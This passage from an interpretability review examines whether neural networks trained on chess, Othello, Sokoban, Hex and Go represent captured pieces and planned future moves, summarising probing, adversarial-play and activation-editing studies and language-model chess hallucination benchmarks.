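Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, question whether the board that a probe reads from a model affects the model's moves. They trained 24 chess transformers, using six sets of games and four training methods, and had programs play White against them. Each program made only legal moves but tried to lead the model into an invalid reply. Every model could be made to fail, even those that predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games.

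One of the programs chose the moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model depended on the board the probe reads, this should have been an effective way to cause illegal moves. It was often less effective than random play, so Balogh and Jelasity infer that the causal link between the probed board and the predicted move is weak.

The count of invalid replies includes predictions that the game is over when it is not. An appendix counts these predictions separately from illegal moves. The table gives the share of games in which each program succeeded against the model trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games.

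| How White chooses its moves | Any invalid reply | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97.2% | 44.5% |
| To make the probed board as wrong as possible | 54.1% | 13.4% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% |

When only illegal moves are counted, attacking the probe works better than random play. The same is true of 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, although in one case the difference is negligible. The attack is far less effective than aiming directly for an illegal reply. Illegal moves are the better test, because a false prediction that the game is over is weak evidence of whether the model has the pieces in the right places. The results for illegal moves suggest at least some link.

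The first of Balogh and Jelasity's two further arguments concerns the illegal moves that the attack on the probe produces. If a model chose its move from a mistaken board, the move should be legal on that board. For the model in the table, it was in only 14% of cases. The share was higher for models trained on less data, reaching 57.5% for one, but was low for most of the better models. In most of these failures, the probe's board was good enough to show that the move was illegal.

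The second argument uses gradients. The researchers calculated which small changes to the final-layer activations would most affect the probe's error and which would most affect the next-token prediction error. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 24 models. Their average cosine similarity was at most 0.034, about as expected for two random directions in 768 dimensions.

Both arguments depend on probes that read only the final layer. In the editing experiments, changing the board representation there has little or no effect, even in models that respond strongly to changes in the middle layers. After the final layer, only a simple readout turns the activations into scores for the next token. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, and such a readout cannot work these out from a plain record of the board, so the model must have done so earlier. A board that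 is still readable in the final layer can therefore be left over from that work, and if it is, the near-right angles are to be expected.

The probes' own errors also complicate the comparison. For the model in the table, the probe was right on 95.5% of squares overall, but on only 88% of those that held a piece or that the probe marked as occupied. Balogh and Jelasity note that their probes are biased towards empty squares, especially late in the game. A program designed to make the probed board wrong may therefore mostly find positions where the probe misses a piece that the network still tracks. Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as black or white, whereas Karvonen labelled them relative to the player to move. This probably matters less, because their probes were about as accurate as Karvonen's.

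The editing experiments are stronger evidence on whether a model's record of the board affects its moves, because they change that record and measure the effect. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations, but their study limits how far the editing results extend. Against the strongest program, a model trained on 16 million human games gave an invalid reply in about 39% of games that began with familiar moves and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The chess edits used positions from ordinary games. A model could rely on its board record in those positions but follow the rules much less consistently in unfamiliar ones.

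Researchers could combine the two approaches. Suppose one of these programs leads a model to move a rook through a square that holds a pawn. A probe in the middle layers might read that square as empty, which would mean the network has wrongly recorded the pawn as absent. Researchers could then add the pawn's direction and see whether the illegal move disappears. If it does, the error came from the network's record of the board. If the middle layers already represent the pawn, the error comes from how the model uses that record, or from a route to the next move that bypasses it.

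## Pieces that have left the board

After Black takes the bishop on h6, White has only the bishop on f1, so a network that represents the current board could work out that a bishop is missing without storing anything about the capture. To find out whether a network keeps a record of captured pieces, researchers have to test for facts that the current board does not show, such as when Black took the bishop.

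### Two games that reach the same position

The cleanest test compares games that arrive at one position by different routes. The running example can be rearranged to give such a pair:

| Move | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e4 e5 | d4 h6 |
| 2 | Nf3 Nc6 | Bxh6 gxh6 |
| 3 | d4 h6 | Nf3 Nc6 |
| 4 | Bxh6 gxh6 | e4 e5 |
| 5 | Bc4 Bg7 | Bc4 Bg7 |

Black takes the bishop on move 4 in game A and on move 2 in game B. After move 5, the two games have the same board, castling rights, move counters and earlier positions that could still recur, so they are equivalent under the rules from here on. Both games also end with the same moves, so the latest token does not distinguish them. If a probe could use the activations after move 5 to identify the move on which Black took the bishop, it would be reading history that the position does not contain.

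A test would need many such pairs with different pieces and openings, or the probe might just learn to recognise these two games. A positive result would also need support from an intervention, because attention could copy old moves forward without any later layer using them.

A network trained on human games might use this history to estimate how skilled the players are. Karvonen found that Chess-GPT estimates player skill, and a player who gives up a bishop for a pawn is probably not very strong. The estimate could therefore retain a trace of the exchange, and a probe for the missing bishop might detect weak play instead. The pair above partly controls for this, since White makes the same mistake in both games.

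### How similar the activations are

Davis and colleagues ran a coarser version of this test, in which chess games had to match only in the arrangement of pieces on the board. Each group contained at least ten games. For each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity within each group and subtracted the average similarity of vectors in general. The table shows the result next to the accuracy of their linear probe for the board.

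| Layer | Similarity above the baseline | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.04 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 93% |
| 12 | 0.70 | 94% |

Davis and colleagues conclude that the representation is path-independent, meaning that it depends on the position and not on the moves that led to it. Their test supports a weaker claim, because the vectors it compared were similar but not identical.

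The size of the remaining difference is uncertain because the published figures give the gap to the baseline, but not the baseline, which is the average similarity of unrelated vectors. If the baseline were 0, vectors for the same board would have a similarity of 0.70 in the last layer, and roughly 30% of their squared length would vary from one game to another. If it were 0.25, the similarity would be 0.95 and about 5% would vary.

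Even 5% is more than enough to encode captures. Suppose two vectors are identical except for one signal that makes up 1% of their squared length and points in opposite directions depending on when Black took the bishop. Their cosine similarity would still be 0.98, but a linear probe could separate them perfectly. The variation could equally well come from something else, such as the latest move or the castling rights.

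The comparison may also make the network look less sensitive to how a position was reached than it is. Positions that ten or more sequences reach are probably mostly from the opening, so the games in a group tend to have similar lengths and many moves in common, which the baseline doesn't control for. In the late layers, similarity keeps rising after the probe's accuracy has peaked, so a better record of the board is unlikely to explain the rise. It may instead occur because the last layers prepare the prediction, and two games with the same board usually have the same likely next moves. A fairer baseline would use pairs of games of equal length whose boards differ by one piece.

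### The "flipped" signal in Othello-GPT

The evidence for a record that goes beyond the current position is clearer in Othello. Discs never leave the board, but a flip replaces a disc of one colour with one of the other. In one of their editing experiments, Nanda and colleagues used a probe for the discs that the latest move had flipped. They report the probe's F1 score instead of its accuracy because most discs are not flipped on any given move. The score rises from 74.8 at the first layer listed to 97.1 at the sixth, then falls to 96.3 at the last.

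This signal marks how the current board differs from the previous one. Someone who knew the current board, the latest move and the flipped discs could reconstruct the previous board by removing the new disc and turning the flipped ones back.

The current board and the latest move do not always determine which discs were flipped. Suppose Black plays on A1, and afterwards A2 and A3 also hold black discs. A2 may have been white, and the move flipped it. Or A2 may already have been black, and the move was legal because it flipped discs along another line. Both histories can lead to the same board, and the "flipped" signal distinguishes them. Othello-GPT therefore represents information about the past that the position does not imply.

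The network also uses this information. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc cut the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486 (about 71%), whereas editing a disc's colour directly cut errors by about 96%. Later layers apparently use this direction to determine a disc's colour, but also have other information about that colour.

The signal looks more like a step in working out the current board than a memory of the old one. Under Othello's rules, how a disc got its colour doesn't matter once the colour is known. An 8-layer transformer cannot track a whole game by applying each move's flips to the previous board because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60. They call the signal unexpected and regard it as a hint about how the rest of the board computation works.

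The probe detects only discs flipped by the latest move. Attention can still read activations from earlier steps, so the network could look up old flips at a later step, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does. Training probes to detect discs flipped two, five or ten moves earlier would show how long information about a flip lasts. The chess equivalent would be to probe for the piece captured by the latest move, then probe for the same piece several moves later.

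### The history that chess requires

Some history affects which chess moves are legal, so a good move predictor has to keep it:

- Castling is allowed only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved. If Black captures the rook on h1 and White's other rook later reaches that square, the board can look as though the original rook never left, but White may not castle with the new one.
- A pawn that advances two squares can be captured en passant, as if it had advanced only one, but only on the very next move. With a white pawn on e5 and a black pawn on d5, White's right to capture depends on whether Black has just played the pawn from d7.
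- A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the state of a game includes a count of the moves since the last one.

In the castling example, a network that correctly rules out castling must have kept some trace of the missing rook, even though another rook now stands on its square. But this trace records only whether castling is allowed, and it would be the same if the king had moved away and back. The move count shows how recent the last capture or pawn move was, but not what was captured. Standard chess never requires a player to know, for example, that the bishop from c1 was captured on h6.

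*Chess-World-Model* tests how well networks can track all of this. It describes the state of a game with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the side to move, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. The researchers trained four types of network on 10 million human games to output the full state after every move. One was a transformer, which can look back at all earlier moves. The other three (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet) were recurrent networks, which compress those moves into a running summary. On new human games, the largest version of each got all 75 labels right in at least 99.95% of positions.

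Games of random legal moves are much harder, partly because they last 328 half-moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games. The table gives the share of positions in which the largest models got every label of a given kind right.

| Model | All 64 squares | Side to move, castling, en passant | Move counters | Entire state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.3% | 97.5% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
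| SLiCE | 85.0% | 98.3% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.1% | 99.3% | 87.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.4% | 99.9% | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The high scores in the middle column may not reflect good memory. In a long random game, both sides usually lose their castling rights early and en passant is rarely possible, so a model that always answered "none" would be right most of the time. Positions in which a king and rook have moved away and returned would be a better test. Game length also explains some of the errors on the counters. Gated DeltaNet gets the entire state right in 87% of positions between steps 160 and 180 but in only 13% between steps 240 and 260. On random games cut to the lengths of human ones, all four models scored between 96.6% and 99.0% on the entire state.

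These models are trained to output the state, so their results show what the architectures can learn under direct supervision. Chess-GPT is not supervised this way and may retain less of the state. None of the 75 labels records a captured piece, so a network could score perfectly without retaining any information about captured pieces.

### Past positions as input

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives the last eight positions as input, as did Leela's original version. A probe that detected a bishop soon after its capture might therefore only be detecting it in the earlier positions, where it was still on the board.

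McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations, including material, the total value of each side's pieces. They also fitted a model that predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece type. As AlphaZero trained, this model's weights approached the conventional piece values, such as about three pawns for a bishop.

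The material score depends on which pieces are missing, but it does not reliably identify them. After the exchange on h6, White has lost a bishop for a pawn and is down about two points, and losing a knight for a pawn would give almost the same score. The score can also be calculated from the current board alone, so a network can represent it without any information about earlier captures.

### Pieces that language models wrongly take to be present

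General-purpose language models sometimes describe a chess position as if it contained a piece that isn't there. Two studies of models from the spring of 2026 and earlier show why such an error doesn't necessarily mean that the model's internal representation of the board is outdated.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with seven types of chess question. One type gives the model a list of 25 to 88 moves, without a board, and asks how many pieces one side has lost. This is the closest any of the seven comes to asking directly whether a certain piece is still on the board. The table shows how often four models answered this question wrongly, with and without extended reasoning.

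| Model | Wrong without extended reasoning | Wrong with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.3% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.5 gets most answers wrong when it must respond immediately, but all of them right when it can write out intermediate steps. It therefore has the information it needs, but usually can't work out the answer immediately. Its right answers don't prove that it keeps an internal record of captured pieces, because the move list marks every capture with an "x". A model can count White's captures to find how many black pieces were lost without knowing which ones. Liu and colleagues note that their questions measure only what models state, which may differ from what the models represent internally.

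The prompt can also introduce a false piece. In another condition, Liu and colleagues showed the correct board together with a line of standard position notation (FEN) in which two pieces had swapped places. GPT-5.5's error rate across all seven question types rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. An error caused by the incorrect FEN need not involve memory.

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked six models to explain chess moves and had a judge model with chess tools check each claim in the explanations. Without tools of their own, the models made false claims at rates from 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5% for Qwen3-8B. The true rates may be higher, because human players often found mistakes in claims that the judge had accepted. Many of the open models' errors were about the board itself, including which squares pieces were on. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly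 avoided these errors but lost track of the position in longer lines of hypothetical moves.

The models in this study received only the current position and the move to explain, so a piece they wrongly placed on the board could not be left over from earlier in the game. One likely source of such errors is the notation, which writes empty squares as numbers. In the running example, White's back row after the exchange is "RN1QKB1R", where the first 1 stands for the empty c1. A model that skips this 1 will put the queen on c1. In an example from Hebbar and colleagues, Qwen3-32B left out the empty square at the end of the row "r2q1rk1" and counted seven squares instead of eight. It then kept rereading the row until it ran out of space, and never discussed the move.

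The errors in longer lines bear more directly on departed pieces. If a model writes a line that includes the exchange on h6 and then moves the captured bishop again, it may have failed to update an internal board, or it may have updated the board correctly and then written a familiar continuation that ignores it. The text would be the same in both cases. With an open model such as Qwen3, researchers could probe the activations just before the error and edit the bishop's signal, much as they have edited pieces in Chess-GPT.

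If the model's representation of the board were outdated, it would contain a signal that the bishop is still present. A record that Black had captured the bishop should make the model less likely to play as if the bishop were still there, so evidence of such a record is more likely to be found in games that the model continues correctly.

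## Pieces that are not there yet

In the example game after Black's capture on h6, White's remaining bishop could go to b5, where it would attack the knight on c6. The strength of that move depends on what the bishop could do from b5, so representing the bishop there before it moves would be useful to a network that picks strong moves but of little use to one that continues random games.

In a random Othello game, every legal move is equally likely to come next, so the best possible prediction depends only on the current board. Othello-GPT has to identify the squares where the next disc may land, since those squares are its output. The disc after that will also land at random, and guessing where would not improve the prediction of the next move.

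The network inside Leela Chess Zero has a different target. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that it learns to match the results of a search program, which tries out many lines of play from each position. If the search explores move m a total of N(m) times, the network should output

- P(m) = N(m) / (sum of N over all legal moves)

These counts depend on positions several moves ahead, but the network receives only the current one. Representing later moves would help it predict what the search finds.

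### A rook on its way to h4

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their study with a puzzle that White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then goes from d4 to h4 with checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. Until then, h4 is empty. If the activations on h4 help Leela find the knight move, they could carry different kinds of information:

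| Reading | What the activations on h4 would carry | What this reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A future piece | A signal like the one for a rook that already stands on h4 | A probe trained on actual rooks responds on h4 |
| A future move | A link between d4 and h4 | A probe can identify the rook's starting square from h4 |
| An important square | A mark that h4 matters, whichever piece goes there | Cutting the rook's lines from h4 does no more harm than cutting a knight's |

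To find positions that require looking ahead, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and used a much smaller chess network as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves no more than 10% probability and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, often because one player sacrifices a piece and the other takes it. Most of the effects below are weaker in the other puzzles.

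Leela's network keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares and scores a move using the final vectors of the squares where it starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares involved. For each puzzle, they made a second position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move but hardly affects the small network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced one square's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the changed position. If the winning move's score falls, the original vector contained information that the score depends on.

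In the example, only the input for h6 differs, so replacing that square's vector has the largest effect in the early layers, as expected. In the middle layers the largest effect comes from h4, and in the late layers from g6, where the knight lands. Averaged over all puzzles, replacing the third move's target square at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. As a control, the researchers set aside the changed square and the two target squares in each puzzle and took the most influential of the remaining 61. Its average effect was 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%.

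The third move's target square therefore contains unusually important information. But this fits all three readings, since the square where White gives mate is important whichever reading is correct.

The information then has to reach g6, where the network computes the score for the knight move. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries it there. The head has 4,096 links between squares, and in 29.8% of puzzles the strongest one runs from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this one link to zero lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 links together has a much smaller effect.

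### What the probe and the piece lines add

The probe in this study has the same form as an attention head. Given the first move's target, g6 in the example, it scores every square y as a possible target of the third move:

- score(y) = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(g6)) + c

Here h(y) is the vector for square y, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a constant. The probe picks the right square in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

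An untrained network is a weak baseline because a trained one could represent checks, attacks and weak squares on the current board, and a probe could learn to infer the strongest follow-up from these. The small network would be a stricter baseline because it has learned some chess but cannot solve these puzzles.

The 92% figure also covers only the target square, so the probe could reach it if the network merely marked that square as important. A second probe predicts the starting square, d4, from the vectors for h4 and the other squares. Its success would favour the move reading, but often only one or two pieces can reach a given square, so the probe could easily find the right one if the network represents how pieces move.

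A further experiment is better evidence against pure importance. Leela has attention heads whose links follow the moves of one type of piece, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook makes the third move, they cut all links out of its target square in the rook heads, except the link to the square it comes from. Leela can then still represent the rook's move but is less able to use what the rook would attack from its new square. They used only puzzles that continue after the third move, so that the move had consequences to work out.

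Cutting the links from the square where the piece would arrive, in the heads for that piece type, lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting links in the heads for other piece types, or from a random square, had little effect. The network seems to compute what the arriving piece would do from a square it has not reached, since marking the square as generally important would not explain why the heads for that piece matter so much more.

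A rook's path to its new square lies along the same lines as its later attacks, so cutting links from h4 to e4, f4 and g4 could interfere with checking that the path is clear. Separate results for knights would avoid this problem because knights jump, but Jenner and colleagues report the pieces together.

The network could compute an attack from h4 without a signal like the one for an actual rook. Computing that attack would also not amount to storing the future board. Black's pawn presumably captures from h7, which opens the h-file for the rook, so the mate depends on h7 being empty by then. A full record of the later position would represent the empty h7 as well as the rook on h4. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, replaced the vectors of the squares that pieces start from and found negligible effects. These experiments detect only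 where pieces arrive, though the network might store their departures elsewhere.

The effect of the opponent's future pieces is also harder to detect. Probes can find the square of the opponent's reply with high accuracy, but replacing the vector there has no clear effect when that square differs from the player's own target squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that Leela would rate the first move just as highly without representing the opponent's best defence.

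### Longer lines and lines that Leela does not play

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. Probes become less accurate with distance, and for the seventh move they are only slightly more accurate than probes on a random network. The fifth move's square has a strong effect when the opponent captures on both squares the player has just moved to and the player's third piece lands on a new square. The effect is barely visible when the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just reached. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves in some types of puzzle, so the network appears to use the same mechanism for several distances.

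To test whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. The two lines, A and B, had to lead to different squares, and Leela had to give each later move a probability of at least 70% once the preceding moves had been played. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified.

Replacing the information on the third-move square of line B often made Leela more likely to choose line A, and vice versa. Suppose line A ends with a rook on h4 and line B with a bishop on b5. Disrupting the information on b5 would then make the network more likely to choose the rook line. That information must therefore support the bishop line specifically, rather than mark b5 as a generally busy square. In puzzles where both lines begin with a sacrifice, L12H12 also links squares within each line but not between the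 two lines.

The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line and vary by puzzle type. Cruz leaves open whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

Sandmann and colleagues ran a larger test of lines that Leela does not play. They fed the activations after each layer into the part of the network that outputs moves, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gives the right move but the final layer gives a different one. In all of them, Leela finds the rest of the winning line once someone plays the first move for it.

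In these puzzles, a probe can still find the third move of the rejected line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. Part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a random network also do worse on them. The information also influences the output. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing the single L12H12 link lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

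Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final choice to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles when they steered its activations against this preference. Leela can therefore represent a move and then not play it. If it did not play the knight sacrifice in the example, the information on h4 would be about a rook that will probably never reach that square.

### Planned pushes in Sokoban

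A future piece is easier to distinguish from a future move in Sokoban than in chess. The player walks around a small maze and pushes boxes onto target squares, but cannot pull them. A box that reaches its target can stay there, in which case the target square will hold a box but no box will be pushed off it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how boxes move. Its network has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight grid and updates them three times before each action.

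The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it will not. A probe given only the network's 32 numbers for that square does far better than one given the raw input. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helps the network probe but considerably helps the raw-input probe. The agent therefore seems to store its plan square by square. If the probe predicts "right" for an empty square, a box should arrive there later and then leave to the right.

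Consider a corridor of four squares with a box on the first and a target on the last:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Box | Empty | Empty | Empty target |
| Signal for a box that will arrive | Low | High | High | High |
| Signal for a push to the right | High | High | High | Low |

The probes cannot distinguish between the last two rows because their labels describe pushes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related network without relying on probes, and its findings match the row for pushes. Single channels, each with one number per square, contain the plan. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The signal spreads one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative contributions keep it from running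 past the target.

Other channels mark where the targets are, and some of these also mark the boxes and the agent. The network thus seems to represent planned pushes separately from the boxes currently on the board. These labels come from inspecting the channels by hand, but a simple automatic labelling method supported them on four other training runs.

The signal can also appear on squares that no box will reach, because the network, like Leela, represents moves that it does not go on to make. When two routes to a target are equally good, the channels represent both at first. The stronger representation then suppresses the other within a few steps. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both representations stayed active.

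Some channels also separate pushes by time. If one box will cross a square soon and another will cross it later in a different direction, a short-term channel represents the first push and a long-term channel represents the second. A channel that only marked the square as important could not distinguish the two pushes, since both involve the same square.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with vectors from random probes as a control.

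| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same edit, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |
| Send the agent the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same edit, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |

The edits work best at the last layer, and the network clearly uses this information. Random vectors also succeed fairly often in the earlier layers, so a 56% success rate is less impressive than it looks.

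The "never" edits are especially relevant to absence because they mark squares where something will not happen. Without them, the edits succeeded less often, particularly when the aim was to redirect the agent. Bush and colleagues infer that avoiding certain squares matters more for the agent's route than for the boxes' routes.

But "never" has the same problem as "empty" in the Othello probes, since adding its vector may only lower the signals for the four directions. The results of Taufeeque and colleagues support this reading, at least for boxes. Obstacles produce negative values in the channels that mark pushes with positive ones, and these negative values spread back along a blocked route and erase it. The network can therefore represent "no push here" without a separate channel.

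Direct edits to the channels for box movement changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits along probe directions. For the agent's own movement, direct edits worked in 53.2% of cases and probe edits in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes using channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect it. An edit along a chess probe's direction for "rook to h4" could have the same weakness.

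The plan also develops over time, unlike a fixed map of important squares. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that, within 70 million training steps, such an agent benefits from eight additional steps of computation before it acts. When Bush and colleagues made their agent wait five steps, the plan decoded by the probes became steadily more accurate. They also built 200 levels in which an obvious first push blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of these without waiting but most of them after waiting. Adding the right direction vectors to its activations let it solve many of them without the wait.

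### Empty cells in Hex that no longer matter

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Pieces are never moved or removed. Some empty cells already have a settled role, so the game is a good test of whether a network represents anything about a cell beyond the fact that it is empty.

A cell is dead if the colour of the piece on it cannot change the winner, however the players fill the rest of the board. A captured cell is one that a player can make dead whenever necessary, so players can treat it as if that player had already filled it. A bridge is two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the owner can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

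In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) trained probes for nine such patterns on an AlphaZero-style network that had learned Hex on a nine-by-nine board. They generated 2,500 boards for each pattern. Half of the boards compared contain the pattern, and on the other half its pieces stand elsewhere. As a control, they shuffled the cells in the same random way on every board and trained the probes again. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns have no meaning in Hex. Selectivity is the probes' accuracy on the real boards minus their accuracy on the shuffled ones.

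Dead and captured cells had lower selectivity than the bridge and similar connections, and the network made less use of them. By the end of training, the agent completed the connections it needed to win, but it still filled a dead or captured cell in 25% of the tests for those patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it may do this when the game is already decided and a wasted move doesn't affect the result. These moves therefore don't necessarily mean that the network fails to detect the cells.

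The probes classify whole boards, so they may detect the arrangement of pieces around a dead cell rather than a property of the cell itself. Lovering and colleagues did not change any activations to test whether the network uses what the probes find. A more specific test would compare the activations for a dead cell with those for a live one that has the same number of neighbouring pieces, then edit the difference and check whether the network becomes more likely to play there. The resulting signal would represent the importance of an empty cell. A missing piece comes close to being treated as present only in the cases of the captured cell and the bridge.

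### Ladders in Go

A ladder in Go is a long forced sequence in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. The chase succeeds if it reaches the edge, but a single defending stone on its path, called a ladder breaker, can let the defender escape. One way to judge a ladder is to simulate it move by move, which would require representing a zigzag of stones that nobody has placed yet.

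Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how the Go program Leela Zero judges ladders. The network has 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the 19-by-19 board. Across 50 pairs of positions, the geometric mean of the probability it gave to continuing the ladder was 39.7% without a ladder breaker and 3.4% with one.

Du replaced activations from the positions without a breaker with activations from the positions with one. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the difference in log probability. A change of that size would lower the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7% of the difference.

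This happens too early for the network to play out the ladder step by step. Each block can pass information at most two points in any direction, so in Du's example the breaker needs at least four blocks to affect the ladder move. Channel 118 separates the two positions by block 4, almost as soon as it could. Its activity is also nearly the same when a stone is moved so that there is no ladder at all. The channel seems to respond to a stone in a certain direction, and the network seems to use that response if there is a ladder.

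Some other channels seemed to play out the ladder, but Du found that they had no causal role in the judgement and concluded that the network uses simple heuristics here. The finding covers simple ladders in one of four directions, so it does not rule out look-ahead in other positions. But it shows that activity resembling future stones can mislead researchers unless they intervene on it to test whether the network uses it.

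### Testing for a future piece

The chess experiments separate the three readings only in part. Several further comparisons would use methods that already exist:

| Comparison | What it would separate | Status in the Leela studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of the arriving piece and of other pieces | A specific piece or move from general importance | Run by Jenner and colleagues |
| Disrupting one of two rival lines | Support for one line from general importance | Run by Cruz |
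| Third moves to empty squares and third moves that capture | A signal on an empty square from a changed signal for a piece already there | Not reported |
| Different pieces that will reach the same square | A future piece from an important square | Not reported |
| A probe for actual pieces, applied to future squares | A future piece from a future move | Not reported |
| A probe for every square after the third move | A single arrival from a future board | Not reported |

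The probe for actual pieces would be the most direct way to test whether Leela represents the future rook on h4. Researchers could train it on ordinary positions to detect a rook on any square, then apply it to h4 in the puzzle before the first move. A high score in the middle layers would suggest that Leela represents a future rook in the same form as a present one. If the score were no higher on h4 than on the other squares the rook can reach from d4, the probe might only be detecting squares that a rook attacks.

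A low score would favour the view that the signal represents the move, or that the network uses a separate code for future pieces, like the separate channels in Sokoban. Researchers could distinguish between these by comparing puzzles in which rooks reach h4 from different squares. The signal should change with the starting square if it represents the move, but not if it represents the piece.

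## Boards under other rules and cards out of sight

In the board games discussed so far, the moves and rules determined a single position. But if a network has learned several sets of rules, the same moves can lead to different boards, and in a card game the same bets could come from many hands. Only one of these boards or hands is real, yet a network must account for the others to predict well. It could represent each possibility separately or store only probabilities.

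### One list of moves, two boards

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size as Othello-GPT on several Othello-like games. They define a game by three things:

- a starting board
- a legality rule, which gives the legal moves on any board
- an update rule, which gives the new board after a move

Their variant NoMidFlip has the same starting board and legality rule as ordinary Othello, but only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip. DelFlank has a more spread-out starting board, allows a move next to any disc of the player's own colour, and removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them. Suppose a line holds a black disc, three white discs and an empty square, and Black plays on the empty square:

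| Update rule | The line after Black's move |
|---|---|
| Othello | black, black, black, black, black |
| NoMidFlip | black, black, white, black, black |
| DelFlank | black, empty, empty, empty, black |

The same six moves can produce different boards in Othello and NoMidFlip. Suppose White starts with discs on D4 and E5, Black starts with discs on D5 and E4, and the players, with Black first, choose D3, C5, D6, C7, B5 and D2. Each of the first five moves encloses a single disc, which flips in both games. White's move to D2 then encloses the black discs on D3, D4 and D5. All three turn white in Othello, but the disc on D4 stays black in NoMidFlip.

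Nothing in the six moves shows which game the players are playing. If training included both games equally often, each has a probability of 50%, because the boards were identical until the last move. Black now has seven legal moves in Othello and eight in NoMidFlip. The best prediction for a move x after the sequence s is

- P(x | s) = Σ P(game | s) · [x is legal in the game] / (number of legal moves in the game)

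where the sum runs over the two games and the bracket is 1 or 0.

| Black's next move | Othello | NoMidFlip | Best prediction for each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, C6, E6, E7, F5 | Legal | Legal | 13.4% |
| C4, E3 | Legal | Illegal | 7.1% |
| D1, D7, F6 | Illegal | Legal | 6.3% |

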